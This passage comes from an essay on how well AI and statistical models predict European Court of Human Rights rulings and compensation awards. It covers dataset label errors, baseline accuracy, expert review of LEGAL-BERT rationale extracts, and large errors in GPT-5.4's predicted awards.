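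The 2019 collection also mislabelled most of the cases it listed as non-violations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found that only 1,143 of these 5,263 labels were correct. In most of the other cases, the Court had declared the complaint inadmissible, so it never decided whether the state had respected the right. A program trained on those labels learned partly to recognise complaints that the Court had thrown out early.

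The share of cases that were violations matters when comparing scores. Half of the 2016 cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 50%, and 79% was a real improvement. In the Copenhagen study, 17 of the 22 cases were violations, so the same program would have scored 77%. GPT-5.4 got 18 right (82%) with no guidance and 17 right with either the expert's instructions or the guide, so it beat that program by at most one case.

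This would be a serious problem for Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, in which an AI system drops any plan it predicts the judges would reject. A predictor that always answers "violation" scores fairly well on a set of cases like this, but it would make the system drop every plan.

In the Copenhagen study, the thoroughness of an answer had almost no relation to whether its prediction was right (a correlation of 0.08). Engel and colleagues found a link, at least when the models had no retrieved documents. But their graders compared each answer with the Court's reasoning, so an answer that reached the Court's conclusion may have scored higher partly for that reason. Neither study is large enough to settle whether better reasoning leads to better predictions. Developers should test explanation and prediction separately, because a model that explains the law well may still predict outcomes poorly.

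Good reasoning and accurate forecasts do not show what a model relied on. To investigate this, Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020, to tell violations from non-violations. They then used two automated methods to extract the text that had mattered most to its predictions. One method searches for passages that produce the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. The other compares several ways of scoring words and keeps whichever works best for each case.

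A legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases on fair trials or private life. For one method, the extracts from seven cases neither supported finding a violation nor gave enough information to decide, and for the other, the same was true of nine. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. A second expert, working from the same facts, had picked out whole paragraphs that gave a coherent account.

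LEGAL-BERT may have relied on patterns that no lawyer would consider a reason. Or the extraction methods may have cut sensible passages into pieces, since the expert noticed that important words sometimes fell just outside an extract. The experiment can't fully separate these possibilities. It shows that a developer can't assume an automated explanation of a legal prediction will make sense to a lawyer, but it doesn't show how a current chatbot reaches its answers.

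### Guessing the compensation

Predicting a sum of money is harder than predicting a yes or no. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* tests methods for predicting what the European Court awarded for suffering and other non-financial harm after finding a violation. It uses 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026.

The simplest method guessed the median award from older cases every time, and was wrong by 11,006 euros on average. The best method, CatBoost, reduced the average error by 10.2%, to 9,881 euros. CatBoost is a statistical program, not a language model, and it used a table of features such as the country, the article violated and the number of applicants.

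GPT-5.4 did much worse than the constant guess. Its average error was 25,438 euros when it was given just the facts, and 16,266 euros when it was also told to reason through the relevant considerations. When it was given five similar earlier cases, with the awards and the Court's reasons for them, the error was still 22,051 euros. The small Qwen3.5-9B, with the reasoning instructions, did best among the prompted language models and beat the constant guess by about 2%.

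The models' predictions were particularly poor in cases where the Court awarded nothing, which made up about a third of the test cases, and in cases with many applicants. In a case with 90 applicants, the Court awarded 12,500 euros in total and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted 450,000. In another, with 195 applicants, the Court awarded 7,500 euros and the model predicted 1.5 million. The model had apparently multiplied a plausible sum for one person by the number of applicants.

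The task was harder than the Court's own in one respect, because the models were not told how much the applicants had asked for, which the judges know. When researchers gave two AI agents the amounts claimed and the Court's reasoning about compensation, the agents' average errors fell by roughly half. But that reasoning often reveals whether there will be an award at all, so the improvement mostly shows that the agents could find the answer in the text they were given.

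### Weak models or unpredictable courts?

A model may predict the wrong outcome because it is weak or because the court is hard for anyone to predict. Suppose the European Court ruled for the applicant in 60% of cases of a certain kind, and nothing in the facts showed which 60%. Even the best possible forecaster would be right only 60% of the time.

The compensation results offer some evidence for both explanations. The Court has no published formula and decides awards on what it calls an equitable basis, so several sums could be defensible on the same facts. That may be why even the best method gained so little. But the Court's unpredictability can't explain a predicted award 200 times too large, or why GPT-5.4 did worse than a constant guess, which the model could have made itself.

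The free-expression results don't show whether GPT-5.4 missed signs that a good lawyer would have noticed or whether the facts alone were not enough to identify the five cases without a violation. The sample also has only 22 cases, so the margin of error on the 77% accuracy is about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

To interpret the model's score, researchers could ask experienced practitioners to predict the same cases from the same facts. If the practitioners also scored about 77%, that would suggest the Court is unpredictable, while a score of 95% would suggest the model is weak. Lawyers might do worse than they expect. In an experiment on the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, legal experts predicted 59% of outcomes correctly, while a simple statistical model predicted 75%.

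The judges' votes can also help show whether a model's errors come from uncertainty in the law or from the model itself. The Cubans at the Lithuanian border lost their claim by eleven votes to six, so an expert could easily have expected them to win. If a model predicts unanimous rulings well but fails on divided ones, its errors probably reflect real uncertainty in the law. If it fails equally often on unanimous rulings, the problem is more likely in the model.

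Researchers could also ask models for probabilities. The Court should find a violation in about 70% of the cases to which a model assigns a 70% chance of one. This test isn't enough alone, because a model that assigned 77% to every case in the Copenhagen study would have passed it. A useful model would also assign clearly higher probabilities to the cases in which the Court found a violation.

The woman with the photocopies may not need a forecast. In *Tergek*, the Court distinguished photocopies from officially published books and periodicals because photocopies make it easier to smuggle messages into a prison. An assistant that found the judgment and read it properly could tell her that a lawsuit over the photocopies would probably fail, and that posting the original magazine might work better.
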